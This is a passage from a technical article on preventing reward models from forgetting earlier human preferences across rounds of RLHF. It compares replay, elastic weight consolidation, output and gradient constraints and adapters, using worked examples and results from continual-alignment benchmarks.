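For image recognition, DER++ penalises the squared difference between the old and new outputs. Applying this penalty directly to reward scores would penalise harmless shifts, because the scores' zero point is arbitrary and, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains, can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the old reward model scored two replies 3 and 1, and the new one scores them 8 and 6. Both models predict that 88% of people will prefer the first reply, so the new model has forgotten nothing, but the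 squared differences add up to 50. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry loss ignores such shifts, while a loss that fits the scores themselves penalises them.

The solution is to store the margin, $m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$, in which the constant cancels. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) uses a squared loss on such differences to transfer a reward model's judgements to a policy. A version of DER++ for reward models would then minimise

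$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}\big[(m - m_{\text{old}})^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual loss on new comparisons, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two replay terms. In the example above, the middle term is zero. *Helping or Herding?* offers an alternative, which is to fix the zero point during training with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Both models would then give the replies scores of about 1 and −1.

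The stored margin also protects against overfitting. The label term alone always favours a larger margin, so repeated training on a small buffer can keep pushing the scores apart. The margin term counteracts this by pulling the margin towards its stored value.

The labels are still necessary because the old model made mistakes. Suppose it gave a pair a margin of −0.5, preferring the output people rejected. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the two replay terms balance at a margin of 0, so the new model would be indifferent. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they balance at about 0.9, so the new model would prefer the output people chose. Developers should record margins only after a round of training has finished, since a half-trained model's margins are a poor target.

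DER++ adds almost nothing to storage because the margin is one number. If the two replay terms share a sample, the total for 15 rounds stays at $29N$. The original method draws a separate sample for each term, which would raise the total to $43N$.

### Generated replay

Developers who can't keep old data can try to generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small language model on four tasks in sequence, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks. Replaying these examples eliminated the forgetting, whereas ordinary training destroyed the earlier skills.

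A more realistic test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model trained to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on replayed text almost eliminated the drop in its science and general-knowledge scores, whether the text was its own or came from another model's training data. Ordinary training on the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn an unfamiliar style. This supports storing each comparison's margin as well as its label.

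A reward model produces only scores, so it can't generate its own examples. A saved copy of an early policy would have to generate the pairs, and the old reward model would have to supply the margins. The new model would then learn the old one's mistakes, with no human labels to correct them. This approach wouldn't save space either, because a saved 70-billion-parameter policy takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, 20 times as much as all of Llama 2's comparisons.

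Replaying data, whether stored or generated, cannot make up for a lack of model capacity. Marek and colleagues found that small models trained on enormous amounts of text could not learn anything new without losing old knowledge, even with replay.

### Outdated judgements

Replay assumes that the old choices are still right. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the target of alignment moves as policies, regulations and social norms change. Suppose annotators used to choose the longer answer 88% of the time, and new guidelines lead them to choose the shorter one 88% of the time in the same kinds of conversation. A reward model trained on equal parts of old and new comparisons would predict that they choose each answer half the time, which gives no guidance on length. If old comparisons made up a quarter of the training data, the model would predict that annotators choose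 the longer answer 31% of the time, instead of 12%.

Choosing examples by how much the model has forgotten makes this worse. A comparison the model has correctly learned to reverse shows a large rise in loss, so a method like that of Thede and colleagues would replay it first. Developers need to remove outdated comparisons before using such a method.

Outdated comparisons are easy to remove if each entry records which version of the guidelines it was labeled under. *Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay, lists this as an advantage of the method, since people can delete a stored memory or stop replaying it, which is much harder with knowledge spread across a network's weights. But deleting every comparison older than a change in the guidelines would be wasteful, because a new rule about length, for example, is no reason to discard comparisons that teach the model to reject insults.

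Changes in what people prefer leave no such record, so the developers have to ask annotators to judge old pairs again. If annotators judged 200 pairs from one round and agreed with 85% of the original choices, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points. The developers would need to compare the 85% rate with how often annotators agree on new pairs of similar difficulty, because people disagree even when preferences haven't changed. They can then relabel the pairs on which agreement has fallen sharply.

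Relabelling the buffer with the latest reward model would defeat the purpose of replay, even though it would be cheaper. It would replace people's choices with the model's predictions, and if the model had forgotten to penalise insults, the new labels would make the loss permanent. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) does something similar with a policy's stored experience, recalculating every reward whenever the reward model changes. That makes sense for a policy, which is supposed to follow the current reward model.

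A separate language model could screen the buffer instead. In Zhao and colleagues' system, one removed 14.3% of the examples used to train document search because of problems such as annotations that conflicted with what the support staff did. The share of relevant documents found among the top 75 results rose from 67.0% to 70.8%. That filter checked new annotations for errors, but a similar one could compare old choices with current guidelines and send doubtful cases to people.

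### Data that developers must delete

Conversations with users can contain personal information, and a company may have to delete them when a user asks or a retention period ends. *LifeAlign* (2025) presents a method for aligning a language model to one set of preferences after another, and lists a version without stored data as future work because of privacy concerns.

If developers delete some comparisons from a reservoir, the rest are still a random sample of those that remain eligible. Filling the gaps with whatever arrives next would over-represent recent rounds, so it is better to leave them empty or draw replacements from a larger archive, if one exists. But if many users who reported the same fault ask for deletion, the buffer could lose most of its examples of that fault. Staff could write replacement pairs that show the same fault without personal details.

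Deleting a comparison from the buffer doesn't remove what the reward model has already learned from it. With a warm start, where each round begins from the previous round's weights, that influence can persist. Cumulative retraining from the original weights removes it at the next round, provided the deleted comparisons are no longer in the dataset. This may justify the extra computation where deletion requests are common.

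## Limiting how far the reward model may change

Developers who have to delete old comparisons can still protect some of what the reward model learned from them by restricting how the model changes in the next round. Most of the methods come from research on image recognition and games, and few papers apply them to reward models. The two-weight model of the long-winded chatbot is therefore useful for showing what each method does.

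After the first round, that model has $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$, and it correctly predicts that people prefer the longer of two old answers 88% of the time. The new comparisons require the weights to add up to −2. Training on them alone moves the weights to (0, −2), which loses the old preference, even though (2, −4) would fit both rounds.

### A penalty on every weight

The simplest restriction adds the squared change in each weight to the loss:

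$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, both weights affect the new margin equally and the penalty treats them alike, so both still fall by the same amount $c$. Training settles where the gradient from the new comparisons balances the gradient from the penalty on each weight, so $\sigma(2 - 2c) - 0.12 = \lambda c$.

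| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Predicted preference for the longer answer, old pairs | Same, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 0.38 | 1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.42 | −0.58 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| What people choose | | | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The reward model keeps more of the old preference only by learning less of the new one. At $\lambda = 0.38$ it neither rewards nor penalizes length in the current chatbot's answers, and at $\lambda = 1$ it still rewards rambling.

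Over several rounds, the penalty mostly delays forgetting. If the developers measure change from the latest weights each time, a second round of similar comparisons at $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers the old prediction from 0.62 to 0.54, and a third lowers it to 0.51.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) found the same trade-off in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, where a network learned to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly.

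### Protecting the weights that matter to old judgements

Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), multiplies each weight's penalty by an estimate of its importance to the old data:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues reason that a large network can perform a task equally well with many different sets of weights, so a set that suits the new task probably lies close to the old set. In the two-weight model, $w_2$ has no effect on old comparisons, so its importance $F_2$ is zero and it can change without penalty. For any positive $\lambda$, the loss is lowest at exactly (2, −4). The old prediction stays at 0.88 and the new one reaches 0.12, even though the second round of training includes no old comparisons.

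Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a network on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They scored its play on each game from 0 to 1, where 1 meant at least human level. The network learned to play several of the games with EWC, while its total score across all ten stayed below 1 without it.

#### Calculating importance for a comparison

The importance $F_i$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in a weight. For a Bradley-Terry comparison with margin $m$, the model predicts that people choose the first answer with probability $p = \sigma(m)$. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the margin is $1-p$ if they choose the first answer and $-p$ if they choose the second. The Fisher information is the average squared slope, using the model's own probabilities:

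$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The importance of a weight is $p(1-p)$ times the square of the weight's effect on the margin, which is $d^2$ for $w_1$ and $(ds)^2$ for $w_2$. With $d = 1$ and $s = 0$, the importance of $w_1$ is $p(1-p)$ and the importance of $w_2$ is zero. At a margin of 2, $p$ is about 0.88 and the importance of $w_1$ is about 0.105. At a margin of 6, $p$ rises to about 0.9975 and the importance of $w_1$ drops to about 0.0025.

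EWC therefore gives the least protection to the comparisons the model is surest of. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where importance shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident and correct. Favouring uncertain comparisons is useful when choosing which ones to label, but it doesn't follow that those judgements are worth protecting. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a label reveals most about the difference in reward near a 50–50 split, and *Reviving The Classics* (2025) looks for comparisons with a large $p(1-p)$ for that reason.

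Suppose 3,200 of the first 10,000 comparisons pair an insulting reply with a civil one, at a margin of 6, and the rest are close calls about clarity. If each comparison involves one unit of difference in the relevant quality, the politeness weight has an average importance of $0.32 \times 0.0025 = 0.0008$, and the clarity weight has $0.68 \times 0.25 = 0.17$, over 200 times as much.

This is reasonable for small changes. Lowering the margin on insults from 6 to 5 only moves the prediction from 0.998 to 0.993. But EWC uses the same importance for large changes. If the margin fell from 6 to 0, the penalty (with $\lambda = 1$) would be 0.044, while the average loss on those comparisons would rise by about 0.68, roughly 15 times the penalty. The two are much closer for a fall from 2 to 0, where the penalty would be 0.21 and the loss would rise by 0.33.

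The policy also trains on the reward model's scores rather than its predicted choices. If the civil reply's scoring margin over the insult falls from 6 to 3, the reward model still predicts that 95% of people prefer the civil reply. But with $\beta = 0.5$ and the original model as the reference, the trained policy's odds of an insult rise about 400-fold.

Even in the two-weight model, EWC works slowly when importance is low. The new comparisons first lower $w_1$, and the penalty then pulls it back. With $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, closing half of the remaining gap late in training takes about 170 steps if the old margin was 2, and about 5,600 if it was 6. A short round of training could end long before $w_1$ recovers.

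Halving every margin before calculating importance would help, since it would cut the difference in importance between margins of 2 and 6 from about 43-fold to 4-fold. Another option is to protect the weights that moved most in earlier training, a shortcut that Luo and colleagues use for policies. In the example, this would correctly protect $w_1$, because the first round moved $w_1$ and left $w_2$ unchanged. Confident judgements wouldn't lose protection, because reaching a margin of 6 would take a larger movement than reaching 2. But Luo and colleagues' argument that movement tracks importance relies on how policies train, and may not apply to reward models.

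#### Shortcuts and their effects

EWC normally ignores interactions between weights, because a full table of them would be far too large. For example, suppose old comparisons depend on $w_1 + w_2$, with both weights at 1, and new ones depend only on $w_1$. If training on the new comparisons lowers $w_1$, raising $w_2$ by the same amount would preserve the old judgements. But EWC penalises each change separately, so $w_2$ stays at 1 and the sum falls.

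Researchers also calculate the importance values in different ways, often without saying how. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared several of these methods on a sequence of five image tasks. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC and 84.9% with EWC using the exact calculation. Using only 500 examples per task gave 84.6% and cut training time from 972 seconds to 668, close to the 627 seconds without EWC. A common shortcut, which combines the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, gave 83.4% and needed a very different penalty strength.

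In the two-weight model, the errors on old comparisons at the end of the first round point in both directions and average to zero, so averaging them over batches of 128 before squaring would shrink the importance of $w_1$ from 0.105 to about 0.0008. A developer who averaged this way but copied $\lambda$ from a paper that used the exact calculation would get almost no protection.

van de Ven recommends the exact calculation on fewer examples where computation is limited. This should suit reward models, because a comparison has only two possible labels and a single gradient of the margin covers both. An image classifier needs a separate gradient for every class.

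### Holding on to the old model's outputs

A penalty can also apply to what the model predicts instead of to its weights. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, record the old network's outputs on the new task's images before training begins. They then train the network to fit the new labels while keeping its old outputs on those same images. For a reward model, with $p_{\text{old}}$ as the old model's prediction for a new comparison, the loss would be

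$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[-p_{\text{old}}\log\sigma(m) - (1-p_{\text{old}})\log(1-\sigma(m))\big]$$

The two terms conflict in the two-weight model. The old model predicts that 88% of people will choose the longer of two new answers, but only 12% do. With $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise is to predict 50%. Both weights fall by 1, to (1, −1), and the prediction on the old comparisons drops to 0.73. The plain penalty gives the same result with $\lambda = 0.38$.

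Li and Hoiem avoid this contradiction by giving each task its own output layer, or head, on top of shared layers. The old head can keep its answers while a new head learns different ones. The recorded outputs then keep the shared layers from changing in ways that would spoil the old head's answers.

Matching the old model's recorded outputs on new inputs protects earlier preferences least where the query distribution has narrowed most. In the two-weight model, every new comparison depends only on $w_1 + w_2$, so the weights (0, −2), which forget the earlier preference, give the same outputs on new comparisons as (2, −4), which don't. Similarly, if a new batch contains no insults, the recorded outputs include no example of the old model scoring an insult low, so the layers that detect insults could change without raising the loss.

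Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may represent the old task poorly, but their method still preserved old abilities well in experiments that started with networks trained on large datasets and added smaller tasks. Old abilities declined much more with A-LTM, a nearly identical method, when its developers went from small datasets to large ones, and they concluded that they needed the original data. RLHF can resemble the A-LTM case, since Llama 2's weekly batches grew about 45-fold.

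A related penalty limits changes in the reward model's hidden states. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from much smaller models. The method, ANCHOR, penalizes the average squared distance between the reward model's hidden states and the original language model's, measured on the responses in the current batch.

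They tested the reward models on preference datasets not used in training. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. For example, after training on UltraFeedback, a reward model's lead over its weaker teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data grew from 0.6 to 4.4 points. But in another case, a model trained with ANCHOR did 2.6 points worse than its teacher.

These results show how well reward models transfer to new data, not whether they forget old data. To limit forgetting, developers would have to measure distance from the previous reward model rather than from the original language model, which never learned anyone's preferences. They would still be measuring that distance on narrow inputs.

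### Removing conflicting updates

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, check every update against stored examples. At each step, their method calculates the gradient $g$ on new data and a second gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$, on a random batch of old data. If the two point in broadly the same direction, meaning that $g^\top g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$, the update uses $g$ unchanged. Otherwise it removes the part of $g$ that would raise the old loss:

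$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

In the two-weight model, the old loss starts at its minimum, so $g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero and the first step lowers both weights by 0.076. This leaves $w_1$ at 1.92, and raising it would reduce the old loss. The old gradient involves only $w_1$, so the projection removes the whole change to $w_1$ from every later step. Training ends at (1.92, −3.92), with predictions of 0.87 for old pairs and 0.12 for new ones.

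That calculation uses the exact average over old comparisons. A random batch of 64 sometimes contains unusually many comparisons in which people chose the shorter answer, and its gradient allows $w_1$ to fall further. The method never uses the old gradient to push $w_1$ back up, so these decreases accumulate. By a rough estimate, the old prediction is about 0.8 by the end. Replay on the same batches would restore $w_1$ to about 2.

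This is a serious drawback because A-GEM, like replay, needs stored comparisons with their labels and an extra batch of them at every step. Its main advantage is that the model trains directly on new comparisons only, which should reduce overfitting to a small buffer. Chaudhry and colleagues stored just 50 to 250 examples per task.

A-GEM also limits only the average loss on old comparisons, so the loss on invented citations can rise if the loss on the others falls enough to make up for it. An earlier method, GEM, sets a separate limit for each old task. Chaudhry and colleagues found that GEM reduced the worst loss on any single task but took about 100 times as long and 10 times as much memory as A-GEM. A developer worried about a few known faults could use GEM with one limit for each fault, which would keep the extra time and memory down.

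#### A test on a reward model for images

*HPSv3++* (2026) appears to be the only paper from 2025 or 2026 that uses gradient projection to protect a reward model's earlier preferences. The reward model scores pictures generated from text. It had already been trained on 285,000 comparisons, mostly of pictures from older generators, when the researchers trained it on 191,466 comparisons of pictures from a newer one, Qwen-Image. They call their method orthogonal gradient descent, but its formula is A-GEM's. Each training step used one batch of new comparisons and one batch of old ones.

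| Reward model | Old comparisons | New comparisons, visual quality | New comparisons, match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After training with projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |

The reward model gained 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new comparisons and lost 1.1 on the old ones. The gaps between its scores don't seem to have shrunk, although that can happen even when a model keeps its accuracy. The spread of its scores for pictures from an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, rose slightly, from 3.53 to 3.65.

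The researchers credit projection with preventing forgetting, but they tested no variant without it, so we don't know how much ordinary training on the new comparisons would have reduced performance on the old ones. They also didn't test simple replay, although they had all 285,000 old comparisons available. The experiment covers one large change of generator, whereas RLHF usually involves many smaller ones.

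### Separate parameters

Forgetting can't occur in weights that stay fixed, so developers can freeze the reward model after each round and train separate parameters for the next, such as a new head or a low-rank adapter like the one Marta and colleagues used for robots. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a rank-16 adapter has 262,144 weights, or 0.4% of the layer's 67 million, so 15 adapters would add about 6%.

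Freezing the old weights isn't enough to preserve the old preference if the adapter applies to every input. In the two-weight model, an adapter that adds −2 to both weights gives weights of (0, −2), and the old preference disappears from the model's scores just as it would after ordinary training. If the adapter is active only for new answers, the model predicts 0.88 for old pairs and 0.12 for new ones, but deciding when to switch it on is difficult.

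During policy training, the developers know that the current policy wrote every reply, so they might always use the newest adapter. But if the policy starts insulting people again, that adapter will score the insults even though it may have learned only to compare civil replies, and the older adapter that penalises insults will go unused. Choosing by the type of request, with one head for programming and another for medical questions, makes more sense. It prevents interference between subjects but not between successive rounds on the same subject.

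Choosing a head separately for each reply creates another problem, because scores from different heads, like those from different reward models, aren't directly comparable. Developers can avoid this by using the same head for all replies to a prompt, or by training the heads together on comparisons between replies scored by different heads.

The choice is easier with games because they look so different, whereas two versions of a chatbot are much harder to tell apart. In their Atari experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave each game a few parameters of its own and had a separate module recognise which game was running. Telling the network which game was running improved results only modestly.

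The second stage of *HPSv3++* replaces this choice with a gradual adjustment. Part of the model estimates how capable a generator is from a set of its pictures, and the model adjusts its scores using this estimate and the stage of policy training. This works a little like $s$ in the two-weight model, which lets the same difference in length count for or against an answer. All pictures for a prompt share one estimate, so their scores remain comparable. Accuracy on the old comparisons rose from 76.5% to 86.7%, but the second stage also added unlabelled pictures and new training goals, so the adjustment may not account for the whole gain. With an estimator that couldn't adapt during training, accuracy reached only 77.8%.

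Adding a whole network for each task takes more memory. Chaudhry and colleagues tested progressive networks, which freeze the old network and connect a new one to it. They forgot nothing, but learned poorly from small datasets and ran out of memory on two of the four sequences of 20 tasks.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) explores a way to avoid retraining. The model receives examples of people's current preferences as part of its input and uses them to score new outputs. Because its weights don't change, this doesn't overwrite what the model learned earlier, but the paper finds that supplying only pairs of outputs and people's choices between them isn't enough to make the method work.

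### Costs and fit with gradual narrowing

The table compares the methods for a reward model with 70 billion weights, each stored at the usual precision of two bytes.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation | Old comparisons needed | Fit with gradual narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 140 GB for the old weights | Very little | None | Poor: delays both learning and forgetting |
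| EWC | 280 GB for old weights and importance | Gradients for a sample of comparisons after each round | Only until importance has been calculated | Good in the two-weight model, but weak for confident judgements |
| Learning without Forgetting | One number per new comparison | One pass of the old model over the new data | None | Poor: new inputs no longer cover old faults |
| A-GEM | A buffer and a second gradient of about 140 GB | About double | Yes, with labels | Fairly good if the buffer covers old faults |
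| Separate adapters | Under 1% of the model per round | Little, plus the choice of adapter | None | Good between subjects, poor between similar rounds |

EWC is the most attractive of these when developers can't keep old comparisons. If they can, its memory use is hard to justify, since a buffer of comparisons takes up far less space. EWC also seems to need long training. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, where networks saw each example once, it did only slightly better than no protection. This matters in practice because developers often train reward models for a single pass to avoid overfitting.

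Gradual change also makes EWC less effective. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that two very similar tasks relied on the same weights throughout the network, while less similar tasks used more separate weights in the early layers. Successive rounds of RLHF are usually similar, so new comparisons will often need to change the weights that EWC protects. The two-weight model is a favourable case because one of its weights matters only to the new answers.

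Developers also have to decide how to carry importance values from one round to the next. If they keep only the latest values, protection for what the reward model learned about insults fades as insults disappear from the comparisons. If they add up the values from every round, the penalty grows and the reward model learns more slowly.

None of these papers tests EWC or Learning without Forgetting on a reward model over several rounds of RLHF. Zhang and colleagues compared both, along with a plain penalty and A-GEM, on a sequence of human preference datasets, but they applied them to policies. Every method also replayed 1% of the old data, so the results can't show how well a penalty works alone.

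Changes in people's preferences are harder to handle with a penalty than with replay, where developers can remove the outdated comparisons. EWC combines all the old comparisons into one importance value per weight. To stop protecting an outdated preference, developers would have to recalculate those values without the comparisons that reflect it, which they can do only if they still have the other comparisons.

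## Tests on sequences of preference datasets

Researchers usually compare ways of preventing forgetting by training a model on several preference datasets in turn and then testing it on all of them. Zhang and colleagues built one of the earliest such benchmarks to test COPR, a method they introduced in 2023 and revised in 2024. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, then on summaries of Reddit posts, and finally on film reviews, where it had to finish a partial review in a positive tone. A different fixed model scored each task from 0 to 1. Every baseline replayed 1% of the old data.

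### How COPR works

COPR trains the policy directly on ranked responses, without a separate reward model. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. Turn the ranking into rewards. With $J$ responses ranked from worst to best, response number $j$ gets $A_j = (2j - J - 1)/J$. Two responses therefore get −0.5 and +0.5.
2. Calculate a target. Multiply each response's probability under the previous policy by $\exp(A_j/\beta)$, then rescale the results to add up to 1:

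$$P^*(y_j) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_j|x)\,\exp(A_j/\beta)}{\sum_k \pi_{t-1}(y_k|x)\,\exp(A_k/\beta)}$$

3. Train the new policy until its relative probabilities for these responses match the target.
4. For replayed prompts, use the target from the round in which the policy first learned them.

If the previous policy was equally likely to write either of two responses and $\beta = 0.5$, the target is 88% for the preferred response and 12% for the other. Training stops pushing the two probabilities apart once the policy reaches that split. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap grows, so replaying the same few pairs many times can lead to overfitting. The fixed target serves much the same purpose as the stored margins in DER++, but it comes from a formula rather than from what a reward model learned.

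The final version, published by Zhang and colleagues in the 2025 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, also adjusts how strongly it protects old tasks during training. The penalty for an old task grows if the policy drifts further from that task's targets than it was at the start of the round. In this version, COPR and the preference-based baselines used 5% replay.

### Reading the scores

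The table shows backward transfer for both versions and, for the second, the average score on all three tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Trained on | Backward transfer, first version | Backward transfer, 2025 | Final score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weight penalty | Preferred responses only | −0.028 | −0.024 | 0.728 |
| EWC | Preferred responses only | −0.026 | −0.013 | 0.736 |
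| DER++ | Preferred responses only | −0.017 | −0.018 | 0.743 |
| RRHF with replay | Ranked responses | −0.020 | −0.011 | 0.725 |
| DPO with replay | Ranked responses | −0.026 | −0.024 | 0.758 |
| COPR | Ranked responses | +0.006 or −0.021 | −0.019 | 0.778 |

COPR's score of +0.006 comes from the rewards described above, and −0.021 from a variant that draws them from a normal distribution.

The top three rows aren't a fair test of those methods on preference data. Their policies learned to imitate the preferred responses and never saw the rejected ones, so they differ from DPO and COPR in what they learned as well as in how they guarded against forgetting it. EWC might do better or worse with a loss that uses both responses.

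Low forgetting can also reflect weak learning. RRHF stops training on a pair once the preferred response is more likely than the other. In a 2025 comparison, it had the best backward transfer but the lowest final score.

The order of the tasks matters more than the choice of method. In an intermediate version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues ran COPR on the same datasets in four orders, and its backward transfer varied from −0.006 to −0.049. That range is wider than the gap between any two methods in either column of the table, so a ranking of methods based on one order could easily change with another.

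The 2025 paper also tested how much COPR's fixed targets contribute. Without any protection for old tasks, backward transfer was −0.056. Ordinary replay improved it to −0.025, and the full method to −0.019. Most of the protection therefore came from replaying the old comparisons, although the full method also raised the final score from 0.752 to 0.778. Retraining with RLHF on all the data averaged slightly higher, at 0.786.

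### Six datasets in a row

The *LifeAlign* benchmark uses a longer sequence, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trains on six datasets covering instruction following, general questions, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. The table gives a language-model judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Backward transfer | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −9.2 | 39.7 |
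| EWC | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| L2P (separate learned prompts) | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All datasets at once | | 57.0 |

EWC appears to forget more than training with no protection against forgetting, but its final score is 6 points higher. It probably forgets more because it had learned more in the first place. L2P improves on old tasks but has the lowest final score.

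LifeAlign combines replay with two other techniques. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by $(1-\sigma(m))^2$, where $m$ is the margin between the two responses. The factor is 0.78 at a margin of −2, 0.25 at 0 and 0.014 at 2, so training concentrates on pairs the policy gets wrong. After training on each dataset, LifeAlign also edits the change in the weights, discarding the smallest components and halving the part that lies along the directions of earlier updates. Editing the weights on its own improved backward transfer from −7.0 to about zero, while the new loss alone improved it to −4.5.

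A reward model trained with low-rank adapters could use the same edit, but the paper tests only policies. LifeAlign's replay buffer would suit iterated RLHF less well because, when full, it discards the oldest comparisons first. In RLHF, those are the most likely to contain the crude faults that later policies no longer show.

### Forgetting measured in a reward model

In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting in the reward model itself. They split human comparisons of Reddit summaries into two groups, one for posts about relationships and the other for posts about everything else, such as books, travel and cooking. They trained a reward model based on GPT-2 on 52,243 comparisons from the first group, then continued training it on 40,291 from the second without access to the earlier ones.

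They ran the second stage with and without MAS, a penalty similar to EWC that estimates each weight's importance without using labels.

| Reward model | Accuracy on relationship posts | Accuracy on other posts |
|---|---|---|
| After relationship posts | 74.4% | Not reported |
| After other posts, no penalty | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After other posts, with MAS | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Larger model trained on both | 76.2% | 75.9% |

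An ordinary warm start therefore lowered accuracy on the old posts by 4.7 points. The test set contained 45,148 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the loss. Another training run might still give a somewhat different figure. MAS halved the loss and lowered accuracy on the new posts by almost nothing. This is better evidence for weight penalties on reward models than any of the policy benchmarks provide.

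The result also contrasts with Meta's CharacterFlywheel, where reward models trained on all past comparisons gained about 2 points on old batches, but the two projects differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to keeping old data. *CPPO* also trained its reward model for five passes over each dataset, whereas many developers make only one, and longer training leaves more time to overwrite old judgements. For a baseline called Iterated RLHF, Zhang, Lei and colleagues retrained the reward model on both groups together, but they don't report that model's accuracy, which would have shown how much of the loss was avoidable. The larger model in the table has about five times as many parameters, so its accuracy isn't a fair substitute.

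#### Did the policy suffer?

Zhang, Lei and colleagues then trained policies with both versions of the reward model. This comes close to the matched experiment outlined earlier for separating a reward model's forgetting from a policy's. Both runs started from the same policy and used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their reward models were almost equally accurate on the new posts but differed by 2.3 points on the old ones.

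The larger reward model, used as a fixed judge, scored the policies' summaries of relationship posts before and after the second stage. The average score fell by 0.144 with the unprotected reward model and by 0.080 with the protected one. Taken at face value, the unprotected reward model's extra forgetting accounts for 44% of the larger decline. Both declines are small compared with the gap of about 1.4 points between the judge's average scores for summaries written by people and for those from a policy that had not yet gone through RLHF.

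A problem with this reading is that the policy summarised only the new posts in the second stage, so neither reward model scored a summary of a relationship post. Any harm from forgetting must have come through general habits of summarising. The policy trained with the protected reward model also scored higher on the new posts, 2.69 against 2.55, although results varied enough between runs for that to be chance. MAS may simply have produced a reward model that was easier to learn from. Including some relationship posts in the second stage of policy training would have tested the effect of forgetting more directly.

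The paper's main proposal, CPPO, changes the policy's training instead. It gives each generated summary two weights, one for learning from it and one for preserving the old policy's probability of writing it. Both weights are higher for summaries that are likely and highly scored, and lower for those that are unlikely and poorly scored. CPPO's score on relationship posts rose by 0.161 during the second stage. But it was already 3.18 after the first stage, compared with 2.63 for PPO, which means much of CPPO's advantage was unrelated to forgetting.

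Later comparisons were less favourable to CPPO. On the three-task benchmark, it had a backward transfer of −0.031 and a final score of 0.742, both worse than COPR's. Zhang and colleagues blame its reward model, which learned the tasks in sequence with MAS, and call it a significant bottleneck. Their explanation is plausible, since a penalty that works between two kinds of Reddit post may not be enough between dialogue and film reviews. But they don't report the reward model's accuracy on any of the tasks, so we can't tell whether it forgot old tasks, failed to learn new ones, or did neither.

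### When two objectives are compatible

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one objective and then another, with no replay, and test it on held-out comparisons throughout. A DPO policy contains an implicit reward model, so they can measure its accuracy on old pairs without a judge model. They always use the original model as the reference.

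An accuracy of 50% means no overall improvement over the original model. The table shows accuracy on the first objective before and after training on the second.

| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | −10.7 |
| Anthropic dialogues | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | −5.6 |
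| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | −6.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | −9.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | −9.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | +2.7 |
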